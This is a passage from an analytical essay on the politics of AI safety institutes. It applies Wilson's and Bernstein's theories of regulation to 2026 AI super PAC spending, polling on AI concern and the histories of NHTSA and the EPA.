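Leading the Future had raised $75.1 million by the end of March 2026, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections*. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a total of more than $180 million, using a wider count that covers AI developers and a few leading donors and includes groups that don't disclose where their money comes from. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, almost eight times the American institute's annual allocation. Super PACs on both sides also spent money in state elections, according to Chenoweth's *AI super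 PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

The largest share of the money went to a primary in which Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law, and is close to a textbook policy entrepreneur. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Stan (2026) wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that one aim of the industry's spending was to punish lawmakers who push state rules on AI.

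Public First spent about $15 million defending Bores, whereas in pure entrepreneurial politics hardly anyone would have paid to defend him. (Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of their separate figures.) Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

This is interest-group politics. Both sides are organised, with staff and rich donors, and each runs one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one advertisement praising a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another calling a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A group that wants a particular policy from whoever wins has good reason to seek allies in both parties.

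The Obernolte–Trahan draft also resembles the charter that Wilson expected from a contest between two organised sides. Developers would get relief from some state laws, and safety advocates would get federal requirements with large fines. The relief would expire after three years, and the two sides would then have to bargain again.

Safety groups nevertheless attacked it. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his organisation paid for advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it because of preemption. Leicht, who liked the draft, gives two reasons for the hostility. The groups believed public opinion was moving their way and that a better deal would come. They had also built an alliance with trade unions,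 child safety campaigners and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier models.

Groups that want governments to test AI models helped block a bill that would have paid for the testing. Their reasons had little to do with the institute, which had become one item in a much larger negotiation.

Public First may not represent the people who would benefit from safer AI. Much of its support comes from one developer, Anthropic, and Leicht expects the next wave of safety money to come from employees of AI companies who get rich when those companies go public. R Street would presumably see Anthropic as a bootlegger, while others think its founders mean what they say about risk. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, describe the spending as reflecting divisions within the industry, which is compatible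 with either view. In either case, the public's side depends partly on money that some developers and their staff chose to provide and could stop providing.

The networks are also mainly fighting over state laws and binding rules, not over the institutes. An institute's ordinary work comes closest to this conflict when it writes standards, which can favour one company's methods over another's. For example, a developer that lets anyone download its model can't recall the copies, so a standard that assumes the developer can switch the model off would suit its competitors better.

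### Broad concern without organisation

A programme that costs everybody three cents and protects everybody a little belongs, in theory, in majoritarian politics. It depends on what most people want, and in the United States most people want more control over AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

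Answers to such questions can depend on the wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compared five surveys, leaving out any that let people volunteer to take part. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Pew found 52% more concerned than excited about AI and 9% more excited than concerned, with 37% taking the middle option. Quinnipiac found a narrower gap, with 55% expecting AI to do more harm than good and 34% expecting the reverse. In a separate Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

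These large majorities were answering questions about AI, none of which mentioned a testing institute. Someone who fears losing a job to a chatbot may not care if a government laboratory tests whether models can help people make chemical weapons. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half of the people in the AP-NORC poll also said that promoting innovation should be a high priority. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job.

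Public opinion elsewhere may offer less support. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries Gallup surveyed, although people in Western countries express a lot of worry.

On Olson's theory, concern of this kind counts for very little as political support. The Stanford political economist Steven Callander restates the theory in a form that applies to polls. In *Regulating AI* (2025), he writes that politicians can ignore voters who don't know about an issue or wouldn't change their vote because of it. They have to pay attention to voters who would, and to groups that can deliver votes in other ways, such as through donations or a popular message. A poll measures how many people agree with a statement, but usually not how many would change their vote over it.

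The midterms suggest that this is too dismissive. By late October the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to Sledge. Campaign finance observers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. The most that Leading the Future spent on a competitive race that autumn was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races.

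But a data centre is an unusual target because it stands in a particular place, and the people who live near it know that it affects them and what they dislike about it. In Wilson's terms, they bear a concentrated cost, so they organise. Future victims of a misused AI model have no such group to organise with. Anger about data centres could make politicians more willing to vote for AI safety, or it could take up all the attention voters will give to AI.

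The New York primary supports the same conclusion. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could choose either man without voting against it. Broad public concern seems able to make open hostility to AI safety risky for a politician and to give a policy entrepreneur an audience. But this support is unlikely to save a small agency's budget, because most voters have probably never heard of the agency, and a cut of a few million dollars happens in the details of a spending bill.

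### Callander's race

The balance between organised companies and unorganised voters also changes over time. Callander describes regulating a new technology as a race in which policymakers need to learn what rules it requires before the industry becomes a powerful interest group.

Policymakers don't yet know the right rules for AI. If they did, they could impose them while the industry was still weak. But most of what they need to learn, particularly about effects on society, appears only when people use the technology, so they have to let the industry grow. As it grows, it gains political power, and by the time policymakers understand the harm, the companies may be strong enough to stop them from acting.

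Changing the speed of growth may not help. Suppose policymakers would know enough to write good rules once the industry's annual revenue reached $200 billion, but the industry could block any rule once its revenue reached $150 billion. Waiting would then fail whether the industry took three years or thirty to grow that large, because knowledge and power both depend on its size. Policymakers could succeed only if they learned enough while the industry was smaller, or if the industry had to grow larger before it could block rules.

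An AI safety institute can help a government learn about dangers early. If its tests reveal one while the industry is worth only $100 billion, the government can still act. Callander is rightly cautious about how much anyone can learn in a laboratory. A test can show that a model helps with a cyber attack, but it can do little to predict how hundreds of millions of people will come to depend on the model.

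A large market also doesn't automatically give an industry political power. According to Callander, that power depends on how many voters work in the industry and its supply chain, how sympathetic the public is, how much money the industry has, and where its voters live. The AI industry has plenty of money but little public sympathy.

The cryptocurrency industry, which Callander uses as a warning, shows how much that shortage can matter. It was the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections, and its main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed credit for removing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning, and he won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates. White thinks much of its influence came from politicians' fear of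 it, and that one bad election has greatly reduced that fear.

Callander's argument implies that the same binding rule can move through several cells of Wilson's table over time. Early on, companies have little revenue to protect and may not have organised, so the politics is close to majoritarian. Once they have a profitable business and a lobbying staff, the politics becomes entrepreneurial, with a few strong companies standing to lose from the rule. If the industry then divides, it becomes interest-group politics.

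Callander thinks this kind of division is the best realistic outcome, because a divided industry can't overwhelm the legislature and rival companies reveal useful information about the technology when they lobby against each other. The contest between Leading the Future and Public First is at least a start. In his worst case, which resembles client politics, the first companies to succeed use their influence to win standards that favour their own technical approach, and later companies have to imitate them or face rules written against them.

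He suggests two ways to avoid this. A legislature could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong, and make that authority hard to revoke. It could also regulate how the industry is divided, so that the companies with the most money are not also the ones with the most jobs and the most popular message. The existing institutes provide little evidence on whether his first suggestion would work, since most of them have no authority to protect.

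The state laws are a problem for a simple version of the argument. AI companies were much larger in 2026 than in 2024, when they defeated SB 1047, yet three states passed laws in between. Americans had also become more concerned about AI. In Pew's 2021 survey, about twice as many were more concerned than excited about it as were more excited than concerned. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. As an industry grows, more people encounter its products and its data centres, and some of them turn against it. Callander's race therefore has to include public opinion, though the companies could still undo the state laws by winning preemption in Congress.

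### Classifying each task

The evidence supports classifying each of an institute's activities separately. The institute's existence, which costs three cents per person, is majoritarian. Private testing leans towards client politics, though the clients don't seem very attached to it. Standards fit interest-group politics because the choice of a test can favour some developers and testing companies over others.

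Publishing bad results needs a separate row because its politics differ from those of reporting them privately. When an institute tells a developer privately about a flaw, the developer gets free advice. If the institute publishes the finding, the developer may lose customers, while everyone who uses the model or might be harmed by it benefits. The politics becomes entrepreneurial even though the institute has no more legal power than before. By November 2026 the American institute had stopped publishing its research, as one would expect of an agency that depends on developers' goodwill. But national security secrecy or a lack of leadership could equally explain the halt, so it is weak evidence about who influences the institute.

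Gatekeeping begins as entrepreneurial politics and, in the United States, has largely turned into a contest between interest groups. An ordinary test could move in the same direction without any new law. R Street notes that insurers have started to offer or develop products for AI risks. If they refused to cover a model that an institute hadn't tested, a developer could no longer realistically decline the test, and voluntary testing would work much like a licence.

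The table describes the United States in late 2026. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, so in most other countries the concentrated costs would fall largely on foreign firms. These firms employ fewer local voters but can ask their own governments for help. The classifications are inferences from Wilson's theory, and the one for private testing is the least certain because it depends on how much developers privately value the service.

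| Function | Who pays | Who gains | Kind of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a small institute open | Taxpayers, about three cents each a year | Everyone, slightly | Majoritarian |
| Testing models privately for willing developers | Taxpayers; developers give some staff time | Mainly developers, through expertise and credibility; the public to a lesser degree | Client, but weakly |
| Publishing unfavourable results | The developer of the model | Users and the wider public | Entrepreneurial |
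| Writing standards for tests | Developers with other methods, and new companies | Developers whose methods become standard, and testing companies | Interest-group |
| Gatekeeping | A few frontier developers | Everyone | Entrepreneurial, becoming interest-group as the industry divides |
| Funding the institute in exchange for overriding state laws | State governments, and groups that rely on state laws | Developers that want one national rulebook | Interest-group |

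## What Wilson expected once an agency's founders leave

Wilson expected an agency to stay open after its founders left. In *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, he argued that American agencies are hard to abolish and almost as hard to redirect. He worried less about closure than about an agency coming to serve a different group from the one it first served. That risk depends on how the agency began and who succeeds the founders.

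### From alarm to agency

Wilson counted four waves of new American regulation. The first, from 1887 to 1890, dealt with railways and monopolies, and the second, from 1906 to 1915, with food, drugs and unfair competition. The third came in the 1930s and the fourth in the late 1960s. A progressive or liberal president was in office during each wave, and in the last three the president's party had an unusually large majority in both houses of Congress for at least part of the time. The waves were fifteen years or more apart, presumably because these conditions rarely occur together.

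Car safety belongs to the fourth wave. People had been dying on the roads for decades when the campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. The book blamed design flaws and manufacturing defects for a rise in accidents, and Congress passed two safety laws the next year, according to EBSCO's *Nader Launches the Consumer Rights Movement*. So the alarming event need not be a new disaster, because an old harm can become a scandal once somebody identifies a culprit.

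A policy entrepreneur has to get a law through the legislature. In the late 1960s and 1970s, these people often sat in Congress, worked with public interest groups and had help from the press, as Melnick recounts in *Power to the People or to the Professionals?* (2011). Press attention helps because it makes a bill harder to oppose. According to Prospect, *Billionaire Backlash*, by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, argues that lobbyists normally have friends in the legislature who can block a bill, but that after a corporate scandal those friends are too embarrassed to do so, "at least temporarily". The Niskanen Center's interview with the two, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, describes scandals' record of changing policy as mixed, especially in the United States.

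Wilson thought a modest grant of power would look inadequate after a campaign built on such strong moral appeals, so Congress tends to give the new agency a very broad mandate, an exacting standard (such as removing 95% of a pollutant), or both.

Broad mandates and exacting standards can both cause trouble later. A broad mandate leaves officials to decide what it means, perhaps after the people who would have insisted on a strict reading have gone. An exacting standard may be unworkable. Melnick notes that if regulators had taken the health-only standards of the 1970s literally, they would have had to ban cars from major cities. Few administrators are that foolish, he writes, so they quietly consider costs while environmental groups complain.

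AI safety institutes only partly share this history. The first two began amid alarm about AI, but no disaster had given people someone to punish. The institutes had no binding powers, so developers had little reason to fight them, but they also had no strict law to rely on when the alarm passed.

### Why the founding coalition breaks up

Wilson thought the exceptional majorities that create a regulator put the American system of checks and balances in "temporary suspense". Afterwards the usual obstacles return, along with the usual imbalance between the few and the many. The legislator who sponsored the law takes up another cause, reporters follow newer stories, and most citizens never expected to gain much. The regulated firms stay involved because the agency's decisions affect their profits every year. They also have much of the information the agency needs.

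The firms don't always win as a result. Melnick describes how American business mobilised against the new regulators in the late 1970s. By the mid-1980s both sides were well organised, and the outcome was mostly stalemate, because blocking a change is easier than making one in American politics.

The same obstacles protect an existing agency. Wilson argued that a major change to an agency requires new legislation, which must clear every hurdle the original law cleared and also faces opposition from the agency and whoever benefits from it. This protection is incomplete, because a government can appoint an unsympathetic director without changing the statute, and Congress, as Melnick notes, often attaches restrictions on regulators to its annual spending bills. An institute that a president or minister set up without a statute has even less protection, because a successor can reverse that decision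 with another administrative decision.

Wilson also expected agencies to last because a programme that began with an appeal to the common good is "sustained in the name of the particular interest" once a group benefits from it. Between 1950 and 1970, the number of American farms fell from about 5.6 million to fewer than 3 million, while government payments to farmers rose from $283 million to $3.2 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, payments per farm rose from about $50 to more than $1,000.

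Wilson argued that a regulator can gain defenders among the firms it regulates because any regulation benefits somebody, whether or not anyone intended it to. Large firms have specialised staff to handle the paperwork, but a small bakery might be unable to meet the equipment standards or keep the required records for its two employees, and might have to sell out to a bigger one. The bigger bakery may have opposed the rules at first, but it now has a reason to keep them. An agency that began in entrepreneurial politics can therefore drift towards client politics without any change in the law.

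Wilson thought such programmes could be cut. Federal support for local anti-poverty schemes fell in the early 1970s, though he called that cut almost unique and said it took the sustained attention of a determined president, who faced bitter attacks in Congress and the courts. Cutting a small institute with no comparable beneficiaries would presumably take much less effort.

### Two cycles of decline

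Marver Bernstein, an American political scientist, had given a gloomier account twenty years earlier. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), he described four stages in the life of a regulatory commission. During gestation, which can take twenty years or more, aggrieved people campaign until Congress passes a law, usually a vague compromise. In its youth, the commission has a crusading spirit but little experience. Its opponents challenge its powers in court, while many of its supporters relax because they think they have won. In maturity, its officials avoid conflict and act more like managers of the industry than like police officers. By old age, they mainly protect existing arrangements, and Congress is reluctant to fund the commission. A scandal or emergency may then start the process again.

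Bernstein drew on an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, to the railway president Charles Perkins. Perkins was considering whether to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator, five years earlier. Olney advised against it. He thought the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would lean further towards the railways' view as it got older.

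As Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the letter proves only that one interested observer made this prediction, not that it came true. It is still useful for forecasting because it describes a motive that is missed by dividing people into an agency's friends and enemies. Firms may prefer a weak agency to none, since closing it could revive demand for a stronger one.

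The American economist Anthony Downs was more interested in the public than in the agency. His essay *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) described the issue-attention cycle. At first only specialists and a few affected groups care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the problem can be solved. Next they begin to realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. After that the problem gets only occasional attention, although usually more than before the alarm.

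Melnick's description of public opinion on the environment fits the middle of this cycle. Large majorities tell pollsters they want protection regardless of cost, but most of them say no when a question mentions significantly higher petrol or electricity prices.

Downs thought that the organisations created during the period of alarm almost always persist and often still have some effect, which is consistent with Wilson's view that agencies are hard to abolish. He thought only some problems go through the cycle, most likely those that harm a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many other people, and are no longer exciting to read about. AI may not fit, because more people use it each year and American concern about it was higher in 2026 than in 2021. Public attention to AI as a whole could remain high while attention to government testing, a small and technical part of the subject,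 falls.

### Wilson's disagreement with the idea of inevitable decline

Bernstein's theory treats capture as a likely result of an agency's ageing. Wilson thought it depended on which groups surround an agency and what its officials want, and neither has to get worse with time. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, was already sheltering the airlines in its first years. Wilson ended his gloomy 1975 account of regulators that resist deregulation by welcoming an exception, which he took as proof that "there are no iron laws, even about bureaucracies". Officials at the Federal Power Commission had recently proposed to give up much of their control over the price of natural gas.

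Wilson's view of officials' motives also seems to have changed. In 1975 he emphasised how regulators extend their reach. In the last chapter of *The Politics of Regulation*, as DeLong quotes it, he was "struck more by the defensive, threat-avoiding, scandal minimizing instincts of these agencies". Officials write rules for unlikely events because they fear blame if one occurs. Their greatest fear depends on their job. A drug regulator fears approving another drug like thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, more than the less visible deaths of patients whom a new medicine might have saved if it had arrived sooner.

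Ridicule is nearly as dangerous. The American workplace safety agency got into more trouble over split toilet seats and a booklet warning farmers about slipping on manure than over any of its more important actions. Staff at an AI safety institute might similarly fear passing a model that later helps someone commit an atrocity, or raising the alarm about a harmless one. If no one outside the institute protects them when they make an unpopular judgement, they may find it safer to publish methods than verdicts. The institute could then become more cautious even without pressure from developers.

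### Who can replace the founders

Professional staff are the most promising replacement in Wilson's account. DeLong reports that Wilson distinguished officials who tie their careers to the agency, those who hope it will lead to a better job, and those who care most about the opinion of their profession. If an institute's testers could earn more at a frontier developer, those who hope to work there have a reason not to offend the company, but wanting the respect of other scientists is a reason to report awkward results accurately.

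Melnick finds the best example in Daniel Carpenter's history of the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency was relatively small, but its staff built the professional standards of clinical pharmacology into its procedures and had like-minded colleagues in universities and drug companies. Melnick considers this a serious challenge to theories that explain regulation by the power of interest groups.

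But strong professional habits don't always serve the founders' purpose. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson described agencies whose staff resisted new work because it conflicted with their idea of the job. Several of Wilson's cases are summarised by the policy consultant who writes as davekasten. Social Security Administration staff liked sending pensions to the elderly but hated deciding who was disabled enough for a different benefit. Workplace inspectors preferred safety violations that were easy to write up over health hazards that were more serious but harder to measure. AI testers might similarly favour whatever has a clear score over dangers that are difficult to test.

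The courts can help too, if the law gives outsiders something to enforce. In a late edition of his textbook, quoted by DiIulio in The Regulatory Review, Wilson wrote that closed alliances of an agency, an interest group and a congressional committee had become much less common, partly because the courts had made it easier for others to intervene. Agencies now faced groups and subcommittees that were "a fiercely competitive collection of critics". This makes capture by a single industry less likely, but it offers little to an AI safety institute. A judge can order a regulator to carry out a duty that Congress imposed, whereas an institute that runs voluntary tests may have no such duty and may make no binding decisions for anyone to challenge in court.

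Advocacy groups can keep watching after the public has stopped, and the press can revive an issue when something goes wrong. But both are limited in how well they can protect a small institute. Advocacy groups have their own priorities. Safety organisations, for example, opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft even though it included money for the American institute. Reporters are more likely to notice a failure than a year of careful testing.

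Wilson gave reformers no formula for creating great public leaders or agencies that work. DiIulio recalls that Wilson loved stories about both, but regarded such successes as lucky accidents and doubted that anyone could plan them.

### Five predictions and a rival

The following predictions, for an institute whose politics is entrepreneurial, are inferences from the theories of Wilson, Bernstein and Downs, mainly Wilson's.

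1. Attention falls after the founding alarm. The right measure is press coverage and legislative hearings about government testing, not about AI in general. The prediction fails if attention to testing stays near its original level for several years without a new incident.

2. Committed leaders leave, and their posts turn over or stay empty. The job offers less influence once politicians lose interest, and those who make appointments have less reason to hurry. This also affects junior staff. DeLong argues that officials whose promotion depends on their chief avoid collecting evidence that would embarrass the chief, so a less committed director can change what an agency finds. Founders who stay, or successors of similar commitment who arrive promptly after a change of government, would count against the prediction. Ordinary turnover after an election would be weak support for it, since most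 agencies experience that.

3. The institute's task shifts towards what the regulated firms accept, or, where no rules bind them, what the tested firms accept. Private advice might replace published warnings, for example. The prediction fails if the institute keeps publishing findings that developers dislike or takes on work that they oppose. A move towards military work that neither developers nor safety groups had requested would not support it. Even a confirmed shift would leave open how much harm it did. Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, which makes regulation harmful on balance, from weak capture, which makes it less useful than it could be but still better than nothing.

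4. Money and authority stagnate until a new alarm. Melnick's figures for five American health, safety and environmental agencies mostly fit this: after inflation, four of their budgets stayed roughly constant from 1990, while that of the Food and Drug Administration grew significantly. Substantial growth or new powers in a quiet period would count against the prediction, and so would abolition, because Wilson expected agencies to persist. Analysts have to decide beforehand what qualifies as an alarm.

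5. The founding purpose survives only where a statute, professional staff or organised allies replace the founders. One institute that kept its purpose for years with none of these would refute the claim. An institute that had all of them and still lost its purpose would not, strictly speaking, but it would make the prediction much less useful. Here too, analysts need to identify the replacements before they judge the outcome.

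Client politics gives a rival forecast that the institute will last and do the tasks its clients like. The clients lobby for its budget, and its programmes may grow. Wilson drew this pattern partly from agencies that did not regulate. The Department of Agriculture was founded in 1862 after a private association of farming interests campaigned for it, and at first it mainly did research and statistics. The association had made every president from Fillmore to Lincoln an honorary member. A modern institute that gives developers free research and testing could gain similar supporters. The forecast would be wrong if the institute closed while its supposed clients did nothing, or if it prospered by doing work they disliked.

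Under both forecasts, the institute ends up with tasks developers accept, so evidence for the third prediction can't show which is right. Money and leadership are more informative. An agency with committed clients should have growing funds and a full set of senior staff, whereas one that has lost its founders and found no replacements should have neither. Growth would not prove that an industry is protecting the agency, however. Carpenter and Moss note that a policy can also last through inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of passing new laws.

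Both forecasts could also be right about different parts of the same institute. Private testing is closer to client politics, while publishing bad results is entrepreneurial politics, so private testing should outlast publication. If Olney's reasoning applies, developers might want the institute to stay open but small. A serious proposal to close it would provide the clearest evidence. Committed clients would campaign to save its budget, while developers who wanted only protection from stricter rules would defend its existence but not ask for more money. Developers who saw little value in the institute would not oppose the closure.

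## How earlier agencies founded in this way fared

Five American agencies opened between 1966 and 1974, and their founders have since moved on. The four regulators are still open. The fifth agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, only gave advice, and Congress closed it in 1995. Its closure is an uncomfortable precedent for AI safety institutes, most of which also have no power to regulate.

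### Car safety after Nader

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests cars, sets safety standards and oversees recalls. Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, traces its founding to two scandals: Ralph Nader's account of dangerous defects in the Corvair, a popular General Motors car, and the discovery that the company had spied on him. Congress passed the resulting law in 1966 with no votes against it.

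The new auto safety agency started in the Commerce Department, where the American AI institute is now, and moved to the new Department of Transportation in 1967, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Carmakers bore the costs, and they were formidable opponents because one in six Americans worked in the industry or in businesses that supplied or serviced it. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, explain that Congress wanted the agency to force carmakers to develop safety technology they would not have pursued on their own. Congress added the power over recalls almost as an afterthought.

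The agency issued an average of 49 final rules a year in its first decade but only 19 a year in its second. Mashaw and Harfst mainly blame the courts for the change. Companies could challenge a rule before anybody had tried to comply with it, and judges wanted real-world evidence that the required technology was practicable. The agency seldom had such evidence, because it was trying to make companies adopt technology that was not yet in wide use. It lost six of the ten rulemaking cases it fought between 1968 and 1978.

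The auto safety agency also lost public support, partly because of a seat-belt rule it had opposed. In 1972 a court struck down most of a standard on passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. The ruling left only one option, an interlock that stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, had championed the interlock, and it went into the standard after President Nixon met Ford officials. Motorists hated it. Safety campaigners estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned it in 1974, along with any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

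In Wilson's table, drivers are the diffuse beneficiaries of car safety. The interlock also placed a small burden on them, which they noticed every time they started the car. A safety agency can evidently lose the support of the people it protects even if industry does nothing to turn them against it.

The same 1974 law strengthened the agency's power over recalls, which the courts also favoured. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80. But they could address only a small part of the problem. In a later survey of 5,471 accidents, the vehicle's condition was to blame for 130. One statistical study that Mashaw and Harfst cite suggests that a recall reduces accidents in the affected model by about 10%, so recalls probably have some benefit. The agency's task had shifted, as Wilson's theory would predict. But it had shifted towards work that judges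 and Congress would accept, not towards serving the carmakers, who had fought recalls in court too.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes much of this history. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the agency kept issuing a substantial number of rules after its defeats, that recalls did not rise in response, and that its overall record in court was not especially bad. But his own count shows the early fall in rulemaking. Mashaw and Harfst reply that most of the later rules had little measurable effect, so the dispute is partly about whether to count rules or judge their importance.

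### Civil servants under a hostile government

Nader's influence on the agency lasted into the Carter administration. Joan Claybrook, who had close ties to him, ran it under President Carter and in 1977 issued a new rule requiring passive restraints. Ronald Reagan then replaced Claybrook with Raymond Peck, a lawyer who had lobbied for the coal industry. By the time he left in 1983, Peck had revoked or delayed 17 safety rules and proceedings. He also tried to revoke the passive-restraint rule, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision as arbitrary. The agency's budget fell from $259 million in 1979 to $211 million by the end of Reagan's presidency, and inflation made the real cut much larger. The agency also lost almost 200 full-time staff.

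Golden used interviews to study how senior career officials at four agencies had reacted to appointees who opposed their work. She looked for four responses: leaving, resisting (which ranged from argument to leaks and sabotage), cooperating, and quietly doing less. At NHTSA most people cooperated. About a dozen lobbied Peck to keep the passive-restraint rule, and some argued angrily with him on the day he decided against it, but they accepted his decision. Several said the order rescinding the rule would have survived in court if Peck had let them draft it.

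That remark weakens the hope that professional staff will carry on the founders' purpose. These officials disliked the decision but thought it their professional duty to carry it out well. If a minister told the testers at an AI safety institute to stop looking for some danger, they might also comply, even if they disagreed.

Peck often obstructed rules without openly rejecting them. Staff once proposed requiring hooks for child restraints in the back seats of cars, at an estimated $1 per car. Peck kept sending the proposal back and asking for a hook that cost 97 cents, which to an outsider would have looked like the agency was just doing more research.

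NHTSA's staff also had poor relations with their most obvious ally, the Center for Auto Safety. It was the leading consumer group in the field, but officials thought its science was sloppy. In 1989, after the Center criticised the agency's record on recalls under Reagan, fifty officials signed a letter attacking the group. Golden thinks leaks were rare at NHTSA partly because its staff had few suitable people to leak to.

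### From forcing technology to following it

Rulemaking at NHTSA almost stopped between 1987 and 2002. When it recovered, the agency mostly required technology that carmakers were already installing or planning to install, so the industry had little reason to sue. Although it had full regulatory powers, the agency also came to rely on voluntary agreements, non-binding guidance and a programme that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. AI safety institutes use similar methods because they have no regulatory powers.

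Whether the purpose of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) survived depends on how one measures it. The death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell from 4.57 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 1.25 in 2002. NHTSA estimated that the 2002 rate would have been 2.18 without the safety technologies it studied, so those technologies account for a little over a quarter of the fall. Carmakers might have adopted many of them anyway, since 14 of the 18 studied in passenger cars were already in at least half of new cars when the rules requiring them took effect.

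Seven standards accounted for 97.5% of the lives the agency credited its rules with saving in 2002, and all seven dated from the early 1970s or earlier. So the founders' early work was still saving lives decades after the agency had given up their ambition to force new technology on carmakers.

The agency's fortunes still vary with the government. It had 805 employees in fiscal 2024, up from 675 a year earlier, Fortune (2025) reports. No scandal on the scale of the Corvair preceded this growth, which counts against the prediction that an agency's resources stagnate until a new alarm. Staff numbers then fell by 236, or 30%, from the 2024 peak to January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, which uses slightly different figures. Extra demands from Congress have not ensured results. Of 22 rules that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, the agency had issued six by 2022,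 all late. It has also moved to postpone its requirement for automatic emergency braking, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

### The attack on the Environmental Protection Agency

Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970 by merging ten programmes from across the government, with about 6,000 staff in total. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had alarmed readers about pesticides, and millions of people had taken part in the first Earth Day that April. Senators Edmund Muskie and Henry Jackson took up the cause, and environmental groups helped them write the laws the agency would enforce. Industry and local governments bore the costs. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head, quickly brought cases against steel companies and the cities of Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland because he wanted visible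 results and a constituency for the agency.

Reformers of this period knew about the theory of capture and tried to protect their agencies from being captured. Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* lists the safeguards they put into environmental law, including detailed rules, strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue. Some groups could recover their legal fees from one case and use the money to bring the next.

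The Reagan administration tested these safeguards. Anne Gorsuch, who took charge of the EPA in 1981, supported cuts to the agency's budget, which fell from $1.35 billion in Carter's last budget to $1.04 billion in 1983. She reorganised the enforcement office three times in twelve months, and one former official estimated that the office lost at least six months of work as a result. Political aides drew up lists of career staff to transfer, demote or dismiss. Career lawyers applying to a favoured enforcement unit had to say whether they were "tree huggers".

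Golden expected this treatment to provoke resistance, but the 21 senior EPA officials in the study had mostly cooperated. One said they did so "99.9 percent of the time". Many privately waited for Gorsuch to leave. The officials may have understated their resistance in interviews to defend their professionalism, and Golden warns that lower-ranking staff and regional offices may have behaved differently.

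Three less senior employees did resist. The best known, Hugh Kaufman, gave internal documents to the *New York Times* and testified to Congress about the handling of toxic waste cleanup money. The resulting investigations led to the resignations of Gorsuch and of Rita Lavelle, who ran the waste programme and later went to prison. On the morning Gorsuch resigned, staff bought all the champagne in a nearby shop. Yet the senior officials Golden interviewed despised the whistle-blowers, and some thought Kaufman had damaged the agency's reputation as much as Gorsuch had.

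Reagan brought Ruckelshaus back in 1983 to calm the controversy. Congress rejected further cuts, and the budget rose again in the mid-1980s, although analysts disagree about how much of the earlier cuts this reversed. Ruckelshaus revived enforcement and let career staff back into meetings. The agency could do its work again, but the White House still blocked his plan to reduce acid rain.

The leaks worked because reporters, members of Congress and environmental groups wanted to use them. Melnick explains that the groups outlasted the enthusiasm of Earth Day because, in the long run, people gave them money to protect nature or to stop a particular enemy. Some groups also offered members calendars and discounts, and others began with foundation grants. Gorsuch was one of those enemies, so her attacks on the agency helped its defenders raise money. The groups could also threaten to tell voters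 which legislators had the worst environmental records. They didn't have to organise the whole public as long as politicians believed they could rouse it.

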